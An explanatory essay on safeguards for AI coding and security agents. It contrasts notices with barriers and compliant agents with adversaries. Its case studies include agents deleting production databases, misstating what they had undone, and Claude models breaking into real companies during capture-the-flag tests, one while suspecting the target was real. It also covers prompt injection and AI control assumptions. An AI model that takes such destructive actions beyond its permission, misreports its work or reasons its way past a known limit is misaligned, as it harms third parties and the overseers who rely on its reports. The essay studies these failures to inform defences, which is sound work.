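# Safeguards against adversaries and safeguards for AI agents that would comply if they recognised the limit

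## Two assumptions about what a safeguard is up against

An AI agent is a system built around a language model that can run commands, edit files and call outside services to get a task done. The people who deploy agents set limits on those actions, and the safeguards they choose to keep agents within the limits depend on what they expect to go wrong. They may assume an opponent, possibly the model itself, who will search for a way past the limit. Or they may assume an agent that would stop if it recognised the limit but might fail to recognise it. Computer security developed around the first assumption, while road signs and labelled fuse boxes are designed for people who mean well but lack information. Both are reasons for concern with AI agents, and the choice of assumption has mattered in practice since 2026, when agents under test reached real systems.

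### One log, three explanations

Suppose a company lets a coding agent work on all its software but forbids it to write to the production database, which holds customers' live bookings. The agent may change anything in staging, a copy where developers test changes. Its log shows that, while working on a failed update in staging, it opened several files, took a database address and a password from one of them, and sent a command that deleted a table. The server reported success, but the table was in the production database.

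The agent may have mistaken the live database for the test copy, perhaps because the address had an uninformative name or a settings file pointed to the wrong place. In that case, it would have left the table alone if the database had been correctly labelled. Alternatively, the agent may have read the rule and worked out that the address was the live one, but sent the command anyway because deleting the table was the quickest way to finish. Or an attacker may have planted text in one of the files so that the agent would take the deletion for part of its job. Researchers call this prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI agent reads. *ARGUS* (2026), a paper on defences against prompt injection, describes an injection as successful when untrusted material becomes "causal support" for a harmful action.

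Each explanation fits the whole log, because a command log records actions and their order but not why the agent took them. The explanations also call for different repairs. Renaming the database would prevent the mistake but would not stop an agent that had already read the name correctly. Screening files for planted instructions helps only against the attacker. A password that did not work on production would have prevented the deletion whatever the cause, without anyone having to identify it.

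### The terms

A *constraint* is a limit on what an agent may do, whether it is written as a rule, built into the system, or both. A *safeguard* is anything people put in place to keep an agent's actions within a constraint, or to limit the harm if the agent goes outside it. A backup of the bookings table is therefore a safeguard, even though it doesn't prevent the agent from breaking a constraint.

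Some safeguards, called *notices*, work by telling the agent about the constraint. Examples are the line about production in the agent's instructions, a banner on the live server, and an error message that explains a refusal. A *barrier*, such as a missing network connection or a credential that the company has withheld, works whether or not the agent agrees. Many everyday measures can be either, depending on the details. An "are you sure you want to delete this?" prompt is a barrier if a person has to answer it, but only a notice if the agent can answer it for itself.

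A *threat model* describes who or what a safeguard must withstand, including their knowledge, abilities and aims. One threat model for the database might describe an agent that wants to finish its task, can read every file in the project and will obey any rule it recognises. Another might describe an outsider who can place text where the agent will read it, knows the wording of the company's rule and wants the data deleted. The outsider is an *adversary*, an actor that looks for ways to defeat a safeguard and adapts to it. Users and the model itself can also be adversaries.

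A *compliant agent* keeps to a constraint whenever it recognises that the constraint exists and applies. The definition is conditional, so it promises less than it may seem to. A compliant agent can delete the production database every day of the week, provided that it fails each time to recognise what it is deleting. (To "recognise" a constraint, here, is for information about it to figure in the processing that leads to the action. It implies nothing about consciousness.)

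The agent that mistook production for staging was compliant. The agent that an attacker steered may also have been compliant, if the planted text led it to conclude that the rule did not cover this table; the adversary in that case was the attacker. The agent that knew the rule forbade its action was not compliant, but that alone did not make it an adversary. Breaking a rule once to finish a job is different from searching for ways to defeat it and changing tactics when one fails. An action that an agent takes after recognising that a constraint forbids it is a *knowing violation*, whatever the reason, and it fits neither assumption well.

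### Two real deletions

Something very like the example happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine job in staging, it encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. The volume held the production database and its backups, so the agent deleted both.

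When Jer Crane, the founder, asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. That describes a mistake, but the reply opened with an injunction never to guess and an admission that the agent had done so, from which Tom's Hardware concluded that the agent "knew" it was in the wrong. Both readings can be right if they concern different rules, and the agent mentioned several. By its own account, it was wrong about whether the 

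command would affect production, but it may have recognised the rule against running destructive commands without asking and gone ahead anyway. The same command can be an honest mistake under one constraint and a knowing violation under another, so asking whether the agent knew is of little use without specifying the constraint.

The agent's reply is poor evidence in any case. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that AI systems generate such text from patterns in their training data and from the current conversation, and that agents can be sycophantic. A user who has just lost a database and wants to know why is practically asking for a confession. The agent also wrote its apology after the deletion, so the apology cannot establish what information shaped the command.

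A legal commentary, Mondaq's *The AI Didn't Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There*, focuses on the agent's access rather than its state. The agent found a key in an unrelated file. The key had been created only for managing website domains, but Railway's system gave every such key full permissions and carried out deletions without asking for confirmation. Crane also put more of the blame on Railway's design than on the agent. This account persuasively explains why the damage was possible, but it leaves open why the agent sent the command, since a mistaken agent, a reckless one or one steered by an attacker could all have used the same key. It does show that PocketOS relied on notices. Crane said that the project's configuration contained explicit safety rules. Beyond those rules, there was no effective barrier protecting the live data.

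The earlier case at Replit, a coding platform, looks more like a knowing violation. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's agent deleted a live database during an experiment by the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, despite a declared "code and action freeze", and wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When questioned, the agent said it had violated explicit instructions to wait for human approval. It also told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back, but he then recovered the data himself. Since the agent was wrong about something Lemkin could check, there is reason to discount its account of its own motives, which he had no way to check. Replit's remedy did not depend on that account. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation of development databases from production ones, which added a barrier where the freeze had been only a notice.

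### What larger collections of failures can separate

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, reviewed 16,586 issues that users had filed on GitHub about coding tools and models, and confirmed 547 as safety failures during ordinary use. They rated 326 of these high or critical in severity. The dominant types included constraint violations, authorisation bypasses, destructive operations and deception. The sample consists of complaints, so it gives no failure rate per task, but it is good evidence that agents cross limits fairly often without any attacker involved.

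It is much weaker evidence about why they do. Public reports often omit the exact prompts, so the study coded what an outsider could observe, such as whether the agent had write access and ran terminal commands. In one of its main examples, a developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add new code without modifying any existing code. The agent altered a configuration file, the system failed to start, and the agent claimed to have undone a change that was still there. The agent may have disregarded the instruction, but a configuration file is arguably not "code", and an agent that took the word narrowly would have made the same edit. The false claim about undoing the change is a different failure and harder to excuse. Al Hasan and Biswas also group Replit's deletion with a compromised release of an Amazon coding extension, and take both to suggest that agents have trouble following instructions and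 reasoning about context. That may be true of Replit, but a compromised release involves somebody tampering with the product.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), which describes an automated system for testing agents, examines 170 test episodes, from 12 models, that a judge had already labelled unsafe. For each episode, it identifies the earliest unsafe decision and what prompted it. Weak reasoning about authority (roughly, who may permit what) was the primary cause in 48 episodes, pressure from an attacker in 40, misreading of the context in 29, and poor reasoning about consequences in 26. The label "unsafe" therefore covered agents that had given in to an opponent and agents that had misunderstood their situation, in comparable numbers. These proportions depend on the scenarios the testers generated and should not be applied to deployed agents. None of the four categories corresponds to an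 agent that recognised the limit and carried on. Some of the 48 episodes may involve such agents, but "weak reasoning about authority" could also describe an agent that never understood that it lacked permission.

Other authors distinguish only between attack and accident. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) contrasts adversarial failures with "structural" ones, in which an agent drifts across a boundary over many steps although every input was benign. It argues that cleaning up the inputs cannot prevent structural failures. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned models that predict the results of actions, says attribution must distinguish deviations that arise on their own from those that somebody caused on purpose. Both papers are right that the remedies differ, but their distinction puts the agent that mistook the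 database in the same category as the agent that knew.

### Safety and security

Long before AI agents existed, engineers used "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against people who intend harm. *Programming Satan's Computer*, a 1995 paper by Anderson and Needham, is the classic explanation of why security is harder. It is about cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which machines identify one another. Such a protocol may have only two to five messages, yet a flaw in one well-known protocol went unnoticed for twelve years, and a flaw in another, which Needham had co-designed, for seventeen. These protocols are hard to get right because an opponent can alter messages at will. The paper compares designing for a network under such an opponent's control to programming a computer that gives wrong answers "at the most inconvenient possible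 moment". It calls this Satan's computer, as opposed to Murphy's computer, the ordinary kind that merely goes wrong.

Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, restates the contrast for a general reader, saying that a reliable program has to cope with random errors, while a secure one has to cope with an intelligent adversary who repeatedly makes things fail in the worst way at the worst time. The repetition matters because a random error will hit a one-in-a-million gap only about once in a million tries, but an opponent who knows of the gap can use it every time.

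Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, apply this distinction to AI. They define AI safety as a system's avoidance of unintended harm, and AI security as its resilience against intentional attack. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message *m*. To guard against noise on the line, she attaches a checksum, a short number *S* = CRC(*m*) computed from the message by a public formula. Bob computes the checksum of the message he receives and compares it with the one attached. Noise that changes *m* will almost never change *S* to match, so Bob notices the error. But an attacker, Eve, can replace *m* with *m'* and attach CRC(*m'*), and Bob's check will pass. To prevent this, Alice can instead attach a code *S* = MAC(*m*, *k*), which also depends on a secret key *k* that only she and Bob hold, so Eve cannot compute the right code for her own message.

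The checksum is a good safeguard against accidental corruption. In the database example, a clear label on the production server works similarly. It catches errors because whoever makes them isn't trying to get around the label, but it offers no protection against someone who can write labels.

For agents, sorting cases by human malice works well when the agent is mistaken or the attacker is an outsider, but poorly when the model is itself the adversary. Lin and colleagues place "misaligned objectives", a model's pursuit of aims its makers did not want, under safety because no malicious person is involved. Their examples of adversaries are hackers, criminals, states and disloyal insiders. If a model recognises the rule about production, meets a block, tries another route and conceals the result, the case therefore belongs to safety, because no person intended the harm. But the model's behaviour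 resembles Eve's far more than it resembles noise on a line, and a checksum would be the wrong tool.

The two categories also overlap in ordinary cases. Anderson and Needham report that the great majority of security failures in banking systems and utility meters came from people exploiting blunders in design and management. Lin and colleagues similarly describe an overly trusting disposition in language models as a safety flaw that makes prompt injection easier. Using a line in a file to steer a coding agent into production requires both a malicious attacker and an agent that fails to recognise that the line has no authority over it.

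### Scales in place of two boxes

Other fields that plan for misbehaviour sort it into grades. In distributed computing, which studies groups of machines that work together, a *crashed* machine stops and sends nothing more, while a *Byzantine* machine may do anything, including sending contradictory messages to different machines. The grade depends on behaviour rather than motive, so a server with faulty memory and a server controlled by a hacker can both be Byzantine. Allowing for Byzantine failures takes more machines. To keep a group in agreement despite *f* failures, the usual protocols need 2*f* + 1 machines if failed machines only crash and 3*f* + 1 if they may be Byzantine.

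Cryptographers classify the parties to a shared procedure by how willing they are to break its rules. A *semi-honest* party follows every step but tries to learn what it can from what it sees, like a postal clerk who delivers all the mail but reads the postcards. A *covert* party will cheat if the risk of being caught is low enough. A *malicious* party will break the rules in any way that suits it, whether or not it will be caught.

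Neither scale was designed for AI agents, and the fit is imperfect. The semi-honest party is closest to a compliant agent, but cryptographers assume that it understands the procedure, and the agent in the example did not. Judged by behaviour alone, that agent was Byzantine, even though it was willing to obey. An agent that breaks rules only when it seems to be unobserved resembles a covert party, and the chance of detection would then matter a good deal. An agent that deletes the live table openly, in a log that anyone can read, is malicious only in the formal sense that the malicious grade includes every kind of departure from the procedure.

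The scales do offer better questions than "accident or attack?". A threat model for the database can specify whether the agent understands the rule, whether it changes its approach after a refusal, whether the prospect of detection would stop it, and whether an outsider can influence what it reads. An agent may resemble an adversary in some of these respects and not in others.

### "Security" and "control" as words

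The words "security" and "safety" don't reliably show which assumption the person using them is making. Any company would call withholding the production password a security measure, but it stops honest mistakes as well as thieves. "AI safety" often covers deliberate misuse too, and Lin and colleagues note that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* uses the term that way.

"Control" is worse, because it has two established meanings. In business and information technology, a control is more or less any measure that keeps a process in order. Mondaq's commentary on PocketOS uses the word in this sense when it describes the affair as a lesson about governance and controls. In the research literature, *AI control* means safety measures meant to hold even if the model deliberately tries to subvert them. Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control*, by an author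 of the original paper on the subject, lists among the usual working assumptions that the AIs consistently try to subvert safety measures and know exactly which ones are in use. The essay also notes some confusion within the field, where "control" has meant both the general aim of making a catastrophe less likely if a model is scheming against its overseers and a particular way of testing safeguards under worst-case assumptions. Both uses concern a model that works against its safeguards. When an incident report recommends "stronger controls" after an agent has deleted a database, it usually means passwords that grant less access and a confirmation step, and the recommendation need not assume that the agent was trying to get round a safeguard.

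## How an agent comes to recognise a constraint, and where that fails

A written rule affects what an agent does only if it reaches the agent and fits the actual systems. The agent then has to recognise that the rule covers the command it is about to send, treat the rule as binding, and put it ahead of the task. In the earlier database example, a failure at any of these points could have produced the same log.

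### From rule to action

Rules often go unstated because people never needed them. The bookings company may never have written down that the nightly backups are off limits, since no employee would think of deleting them. An agent can sometimes infer the missing rule from general knowledge, but its rule may differ from the one the company would have written.

A written rule may still not reach the agent. It may be in a staff handbook the agent never opens, or in a file it opens only after sending the command. The agent can also lose a rule it has already read. A language model can take in only so much text at once, so on long jobs the software around it replaces the older part of the record with a summary, a step called compaction. If the summary leaves out the rule, the agent carries on without it.

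Some apparent limits only describe the agent's set-up. If an agent is told "You have no access to production" when it does have access, it has received false information but no instruction such as "Do not write to production". For this reason, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". An instruction can fail in a similar way when it depends on a false description, such as an outdated list of which servers are live.

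An agent with an accurate rule must still recognise when the rule applies. If the rule covers production systems, the agent has to know that the address it is using belongs to production. The agent that mistook the live database for the test copy could have stated the rule correctly, but it didn't recognise that the rule applied to that database.

An agent may also recognise that a rule covers its action but not treat the rule as binding. It may consider the rule outdated, or think that only the result counts. In an assessment published on 9 September 2026, Anthropic gives examples from the training of its model Claude Mythos 5. In one, the model concluded that force-quitting a program was technically a violation, but that only the final state of the file would be graded. In another, it noted a warning that running a certain program could compromise security, but ran the program anyway, reasoning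 that it was only an image optimiser.

Finally, the agent has to put the rule ahead of the task. An agent may accept a rule and still break it after hours of work because there is no other way left to finish. From outside, this looks much like an agent that doesn't consider the rule binding. Offering the agent a permitted way to finish could distinguish the two cases. An agent that broke the rule only because it gave the task more weight should take the permitted route, while one that doesn't consider the rule binding has no particular reason to.

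Agents sometimes recognise a constraint and still act against it. Anthropic used a language model to search training episodes for cases where a model did this after arguing its way to a convenient conclusion. The language model flagged between 1.7% and 4.1% of episodes across five Claude models and three stages of training. Most of the flagged cases were mild, and the category was broad enough to include inventing an excuse to give up.

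### A reading of "recognise" that evidence can contradict

Whether it means anything to say that an agent would have complied if it had recognised a constraint depends on how "recognise" is defined. If recognising a constraint includes accepting it as binding, every violation proves that the agent did not recognise the constraint, and even a saboteur who knew it by heart would count as an agent that would have complied.

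The earlier definition of "recognise" is testable because it requires only that the agent's processing registered that the constraint exists and covers the action at hand. It does not require the agent to treat the constraint as binding and let it prevail, since that is the outcome the claim predicts. If *R* stands for recognition and *C* for compliance, the claim is that P(*C* | *R*) is close to 1, where the investigator establishes *R* without looking at *C*.

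To test whether an agent would have complied had it recognised the constraint, an investigator can return it to the moment before the violation, add only the missing information and see what it does. A second group of runs should get an irrelevant note of similar length, in case any interruption makes the agent stop. If the agent stops only when it gets the relevant information, this supports the claim that it would have complied. The claim fails if the agent acknowledges that the rule applies and goes ahead anyway.

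The coding agent may be unsure whether a constraint applies, for example if it thinks there is a 5% chance that the database is the live one. If only certainty counts as recognition, an agent can stay "compliant" by never becoming certain. As in the PocketOS case, it helps to ask about a second constraint, which forbids running a destructive command on a system the agent has not identified. An agent that notes its uncertainty about which database it is using has recognised that this second constraint applies.

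Measuring recognition separately from behaviour is harder than defining it. Investigators can read the *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that a model writes before acting, but models do not write down everything that influences them. Investigators can also pause a run and ask the model what it believes, though Anthropic found that the answers changed with the wording of the question. Interpretability tools that translate a model's internal activity into words can produce false explanations. *Resampling* means editing what the model has seen and letting it continue from there many times. It does not depend on the model's account of itself, but the edited record may be unlike anything the model would meet in practice.

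In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (2026) vary what a coding agent controlling a robot arm must know to recognise harm. In *instruction-explicit* cases, the instruction and the agent's general knowledge are enough to conclude that carrying out the instruction is unsafe, as when a user asks for a prohibited slogan on a whiteboard. In *environment-grounded* cases, the agent also needs its observation of the scene to reach that conclusion. For instance, an instruction to turn on a switch sounds harmless until the agent sees that the switch powers a soldering iron lying on a wooden desk.

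This separates knowing a rule from seeing that it applies, as a test of recognition must. The results do not yet show how much the difference matters. Sun and Zhang ran 36 tasks with three OpenAI models, one of them at three levels of reasoning effort. No agent refused anything or asked for confirmation, and overall between 72% and 94% of episodes ended in an unsafe state. The paper gives no separate rates for the two kinds of case, and because the agents did not refuse even plainly harmful requests, the refusal rate could not be any lower in the harder cases. In two trials on a real robot arm, the agent wiped a bare memory module with a wet tissue and poured water over one, although the module was clearly visible to its camera beforehand.

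The scoring also has the circularity described above. Sun and Zhang define a "failed attempt" as an episode in which the agent does not recognise the risk and tries the task without reaching an unsafe state. An agent that knew water would ruin the module, but tried to pour it and missed, would be scored as not having recognised the risk.

### Six runs out of 141,006

Anthropic's own cybersecurity evaluations accidentally tested the same distinctions more harshly. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. It found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The review followed OpenAI's disclosure that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for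 sharing AI models.

All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an outside company, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the companies had left the internet open. The prompt also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag.

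Three models responded differently. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Its reasoning showed that it eventually recognised the system as real in all four, but it did not stop in any of them. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. These runs did the most serious damage that Anthropic identified, including access to several hundred rows of production data.

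Mythos 5 initially suspected that it was on the real internet. It planned to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and wrote early on that doing so on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the date as 2026, and published the package, which ran on fifteen real systems. The third model, an internal research model, broke into one company's application because it assumed that everything it encountered was part of the exercise. It later realised that the target had no connection with the exercise and stopped.

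Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the 141,006 may include many runs in which a model never encountered a real system, so this figure doesn't measure how often Claude models misjudge the real systems they encounter. The count of six was also incomplete. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which brought the count to seven runs. By then it had extended the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity.

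### What happened when Anthropic replayed the runs

In the July account, Opus 4.7 appears to have committed the clearest knowing violation, and the internal research model appears to be the best example of a compliant agent. The September assessment, which relied heavily on resampling, complicates both interpretations.

When Anthropic let Opus 4.7 continue from an unedited record, it interacted with the real company's system in about 69% of replays. Adding a registration record that showed a business several years old left the rate at about 67%, unsurprisingly, since the model already believed the company was real. Adding a banner stating that access was not permitted lowered the rate to about 23%, and nearly all of the remaining interaction was reading rather than altering or attacking anything. A firmer note from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

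Opus 4.7 seems to have known that its target was real without recognising that it lacked permission. It treated the shared name and its ability to reach the site from the exercise network as signs that the company was in scope. On the testable definition, this is fairly close to a compliant agent missing a constraint that Anthropic had failed to state. It was still careless, because it considered ownership or authorisation in its reasoning in only 1.5% of replays.

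Opus 4.7 said yes in 75% of samples when asked whether it was authorised. When then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's production system, it conceded every time that it was not authorised. Those concessions are somewhat weaker evidence because the follow-up question, as Anthropic reproduces it, also asked what the model should do if it could not point to a specific grant, which strongly hints at the expected answer.

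The internal research model is almost the reverse case. It did stop in the original run, but when Anthropic replayed up to ten actions from that point, the model backed off in only 5.5% of replays. It never backed off when a fictitious company name replaced the real one. When Anthropic started the model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, it backed off every time, compared with 14% of the time for a neutral opening. Placing a conclusion in the model's own reasoning is a strong intervention, so the 100% rate is not a forecast. Still, the results suggest that the model usually respects the constraint once it recognises that the constraint applies, but seldom recognises this.

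When its assigned target shut down, the model spent about 50,000 tokens (fragments of text, mostly shorter than a word) testing whether the internet it could reach was real. Some of the evidence, such as implausibly fast replies, did point towards a simulation. In replays of this period, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time. Anthropic also asked whether it would go ahead if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers it accepted the rule as binding and said it would not, but in 210 of those 225 it continued with the task, usually by arguing that the targets were simulated or by narrowing its plans.

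Google's Gemini also reportedly stopped once it recognised that it was dealing with real companies. If so, it did what the internal research model did in its original run, and the same doubt applies. A single stop shows that recognition can halt a model, but we need repeated runs from the same point to learn how often the model recognises its situation.

Mythos 5 is the hardest to classify. Anthropic replayed the moment at which the model was about to commit to publishing the package, and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took actions outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. If the model took those actions only because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made them rarer. When Anthropic added a line stating unambiguously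 that the host was live on the public internet, the model never published the package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so.

Mythos 5 mostly held back when it was certain that the systems were real, but went ahead when it only had good reason to suspect they were. If recognising a constraint requires certainty, the model could still be said to have complied with a rule against attacking real systems. Its behaviour is much harder to defend under a rule against risking such an attack, especially since it had written that the act would be wrong if the internet were real. The replays suggest that the model put the task ahead of a constraint it knew might well apply.

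The model's recognition also faded during the run. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, about 88% of answers acknowledged that they might. This fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, at around action 1,400. Judged only by its answers at publication, the model would appear to have made a sincere mistake, but its answers from around the time it chose the plan suggest something closer to knowingly taking a risk.

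Anthropic calls this *biased reasoning*, meaning that the model read the evidence selectively to favour carrying on. One of its arguments, a comparison with separate copies of Mythos 5, is weaker than it looks. The copies were shown outputs from the run one at a time and without context, and they judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly labelled evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. But the copies were answering a direct question, and they had not seen a prompt from the operator saying that there was no internet access. A sensible reader who had seen that prompt would also lean towards a simulation.

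The strength of that defence depends on the strength of the evidence. Suppose the prompt made a simulation 100 times as likely as the real internet, and each output the model saw was three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Five independent outputs would multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, and reverse the conclusion. A model that took 1,881 actions had ample time to collect five. A faithful enough simulation, however, would produce the same outputs, and so they would not be evidence either way. In that case it would have been sensible to look for a test that could tell the two apart, but Mythos 5, unlike the internal research model, never tested the question systematically.

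Evidence from inside the model weakly supports the same conclusion. In the June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, which describes pre-release tests, Anthropic had already reported that the model sometimes took reckless actions while internally aware that they were transgressive. In the incident itself, the model called the environment simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of these an interpretability tool picked up a signal that the environment was real. Anthropic considers this only suggestive, and it found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of reasoning dishonestly.

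In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented this, and it tried seven more times during the run. Between these attempts, it broke into a third party's machine that it took to be part of the exercise. It never considered in its reasoning whether it had permission, and only 1% of its reasoning passages mentioned that the machine might belong to an unrelated party. Because the model kept trying to leave, it would be hard to say that it put the task ahead of a rule it recognised.

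### An operational failure or a failure of the models

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs a test). It argued that the models had been following instructions under a false but arguably reasonable belief. The company had told them there was no internet access, and a capture-the-flag exercise is by design an instruction to attack something.

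By 31 August, Anthropic was describing the incidents as a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. On 9 September it withdrew part of the July argument, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed on the basis of what Claude said it believed.

The best evidence against a purely operational explanation is a test in which Anthropic gave nine models the record of the Mythos 5 run up to the point of commitment and let each take one turn. Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of replays, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 held back in all of them. The misleading prompt was identical, so the difference must come from the models, although one turn spent continuing another model's work is a limited test. Anthropic also says it was a mistake to leave certain exercises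 out of Mythos 5's final training, including impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure.

The operational failure remains just as important. If internet access had been closed, as Anthropic had intended, none of these models could have reached a real company, however it reasoned. The models' dispositions help explain why some went further than others once the connection was open.

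Anthropic's July report also said that Claude would probably not have accessed the internet if the prompt had clearly explained what was in and out of scope. This is plausible for Opus 4.7, given how sharply it responded to signs that it lacked permission. It is less certain for Mythos 5. A reminder of the scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came in between. A scope statement in the opening prompt would have been hundreds of turns old by the time it mattered. However, the replays began when the model was already well into what it was doing, and a clear statement at the outset might have kept it from starting.

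Later simulations add to the doubt. Anthropic built exercises that could only be solved by going outside the stated scope, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs. But an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and the models acted this way only while correctly treating the situation as fake in some respect.

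The July report noted that only the newest of the three models had shown the behaviour Anthropic most wanted, which was stopping unprompted on recognising a real target. It warned against reading much into this because the incidents were not a controlled comparison. That caution has held up. The models had faced different exercises and different evidence, and the newest model's stop proved uncommon in replays. Opus 5, an even newer model, almost never held back when Anthropic placed it at the point where the internal research model had begun attacking its target's neighbours.

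Outside criticism has focused more on responsibility than on what the models recognised. In SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and the founder of the security company ImmuniWeb, argues that prosecutors must investigate once a victim of an AI agent files a criminal complaint, and that vendors who use such incidents for marketing are "playing with fire". His point is a useful corrective to the July framing, because an organisation whose records an agent has copied suffers the same loss whether or not the agent thought it was in a simulation. It does not help show where any of the models failed.

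Nearly all the evidence about the models' reasoning comes from Anthropic, the company that built them. Anthropic has signed an agreement for an independent investigation of the hacking incidents by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. Two other METR publications from the autumn are separate from this investigation. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal risk report of August, and describe their review as relatively lightweight. METR's report of 5 November covers Anthropic's use of AI in its own research and is also separate, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

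## What changes when someone is trying to defeat the safeguard

In the incidents at Anthropic, the models could reach real companies because the people running the tests had left a connection open by mistake. Nobody had steered the models towards it. An adversary looks for such openings, so the same safeguard protects less well against one.

### Searching, adapting and waiting

Accidents happen during ordinary work, so protecting the most common operations prevents most of them. An adversary can ignore those operations and attack the weakest point. Anderson and Needham describe a prepayment electricity meter whose designers protected the amount of credit on each token but not the price per unit. A token with a false price could keep a meter running almost for ever, so protecting the credit achieved very little.

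*Why Information Security is Hard* shows why searching favours the attacker. Anderson imagines a large program with a million bugs, each of which would take an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one bug a year. A defender who tests for ten million hours will find about 10,000, but the chance that these include the attacker's bug is about 1%. (Anderson gives 100,000 and 10%, but his assumptions imply the lower figures, which strengthen his argument.) The defender does better if one repair removes a whole class of bugs, or if the part of the system that matters is small enough to check completely. In the bookings example, the company can check that the live database rejects every password the agent holds, but not how the agent would respond to every file it might read.

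A defender can succeed without finding every flaw. Gaynor argues in *The worst truism in information security* that isolating parts of a system from one another can force an attacker to find several flaws and use them together, even though isolation doesn't remove any. Quick detection also limits how long a successful attacker has to act.

An adversary also adapts. A filter that blocks suspicious text may work only until attackers learn what it blocks, whereas a clear label on the live database should prevent as many mistakes in its third year as in its first. Work from 2025 and 2026, including *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) and *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), found that most defences failed once attackers could adapt to them. Some of those that failed were published defences whose inventors had reported almost no successful attacks. More attempts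 also help the attacker. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) used an AI model as the attacker. The most robust model it tested, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but only 66% when the attacker had the largest allowance in the test.

An adversary can also choose when to act, waiting for a holiday or for the week when the company gives the agent wider access. An honest mistake can happen at any hour the agent is working, often when someone is there to notice. The harm from an attack may also come long after the preparation. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a document that an agent reads during a routine web search could corrupt its long-term memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later, with nothing appearing unusual on either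 occasion. A long period without incidents is therefore weaker evidence of safety against a patient adversary than against accidents. None of the benchmarks in the survey, which covers work up to April 2026, tests attacks that build up across sessions, so there is little evidence on how well safeguards cope with them.

### Outsiders, users and the model itself

How much of this an adversary can do depends on what it knows and what it can reach. An *outsider* who targets the agent has no account with the bookings company and never sees the agent's log. The outsider may know which product the company uses, or even the wording of its rule about production, but usually has to guess how the agent is responding. The outsider can influence the agent only through text that the agent will later read, such as a web page or a customer's message. The agent has to carry out any further actions, so the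 outsider can do no more than the agent's permissions allow.

A *misusing user* talks to the agent directly, sees its answers and can try again after a refusal. The user also has some real authority, which makes misuse hard to tell from ordinary use. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) separates requests that merely fall outside an agent's job from "abusive" ones, which deliberately turn the agent to another purpose, and "malicious" ones, which have an explicit attack as their aim. A customer who asks the bookings assistant for help with a tax return may not know what the assistant is for. An abusive customer might begin with the same message, but keeps rewording it after the assistant has explained its job. A customer who tries to extract other people's card details is malicious, because they are attacking the company.

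If the adversary is the *model itself*, it already has access to the system. It can read the company's rules, use every password the agent holds and see an error whenever a command fails. Nobody needs to trick it into acting. However, many agents begin each job with no memory of the last one, so the model may be unable to learn from an earlier failed attempt unless it left itself a note. It also depends on the surrounding software to carry out its commands, and that software can refuse or record them.

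Some safeguards therefore work against only one of these adversaries. Screening customers' messages for planted instructions may stop an outsider, and closing an account may stop a user, but neither affects a model that sets out on its own to delete the table. Withholding the production password limits all three adversaries.

### Why willingness to comply is no protection against prompt injection

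An outsider has no right to give the agent orders, but can use prompt injection to exploit the agent's willingness to take orders from somebody else.

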